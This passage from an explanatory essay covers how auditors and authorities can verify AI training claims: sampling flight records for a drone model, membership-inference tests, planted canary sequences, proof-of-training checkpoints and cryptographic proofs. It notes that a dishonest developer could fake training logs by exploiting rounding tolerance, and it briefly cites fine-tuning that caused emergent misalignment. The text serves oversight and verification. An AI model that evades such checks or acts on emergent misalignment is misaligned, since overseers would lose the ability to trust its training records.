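Auditors with inside access can compare the record with the archive. Suppose a record claims that none of 310 training flights crossed water, and an auditor checks 60 of them at random. If 15 flights had crossed water, the auditor would find at least one about 96 per cent of the time. If only one had, the chance of finding it would be 60/310, or 19 per cent. Sampling is therefore a better test of a claim that few flights crossed water than of a claim that none did. Software could check the coordinates of all 310 flights, but a person has to check many other claims, such as whether labellers marked every wire.

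An auditor who checks only the archive cannot find a flight that the developer left out of it. The auditor would have to compare the archive with other evidence, such as maintenance logs, fuel or battery records, or interviews with the pilots. Few official checks go this far. Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* reports that the Commission will not audit the content of the EU summaries, though it can act on complaints and on alerts from its scientific panel.

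Outsiders can sometimes test whether a model trained on particular data. A model usually makes smaller errors on examples from its training than on similar new ones, so an unusually small error suggests that it trained on that example. This evidence is weak for large language models, which see most of their text only once or a few times. In 2024 Duan and colleagues found that such tests did barely better than guessing in most of the settings they tried.

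A tester who prepares in advance can get stronger evidence of whether a model trained on particular data. Suppose the tester generates 1,000 random sequences, picks one at random to include in data that the developer has agreed not to use for training, and keeps the other 999 secret. If the finished model assigns the included sequence a higher probability than any of the others, either it trained on the data or a 1-in-1,000 coincidence has occurred. A licensing authority could use this method to check that a developer hasn't trained a system on its test material. But a negative result proves little, because the model may have trained on the sequence without memorising it, and a positive result doesn't show how the data changed the model's behaviour.

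A proof of training is meant to connect the whole archive to the finished model. In the version Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer saves regular checkpoints, the order of the data and the random seeds. A verifier picks some segments of the training run, repeats them, and checks that each leads from one checkpoint to the next. The verifier has to allow small discrepancies because processors round numbers slightly differently, so the results never match exactly. Later researchers showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this allowance to fake a log.

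If a verifier repeats 50 of the 1,000 segments in a training run, the sample will almost certainly include a falsified segment if the developer falsified 100, but the chance is only 5 per cent if the developer falsified one. One segment can matter a great deal, since about 40 steps of fine-tuning were enough to cause emergent misalignment in some of Schreiber and Goldstein's models. A verifier should therefore repeat the short final stages in full and use sampling only for the long early ones.

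For the largest models, repeating even a sample of the training takes many processors. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI said it trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors. Repeating 5 per cent of that work in the same time would take more than 5,000.

Cryptographic proofs could let a developer show that it followed a stated procedure without revealing the data, which would answer the objection about trade secrets. They are currently far too slow. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years to prove.

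Even a perfect proof would not show what the data represent. An auditor would need weather reports, for example, to confirm that the air was still during the desert flights.

The drone in the constructed record would be much easier to check than Astra, because an authority could compare all 310 flights with outside logs and repeat the final training stage in full. The authority would still have to take the parent model's history on trust, unless that model's publisher had also kept its archive.
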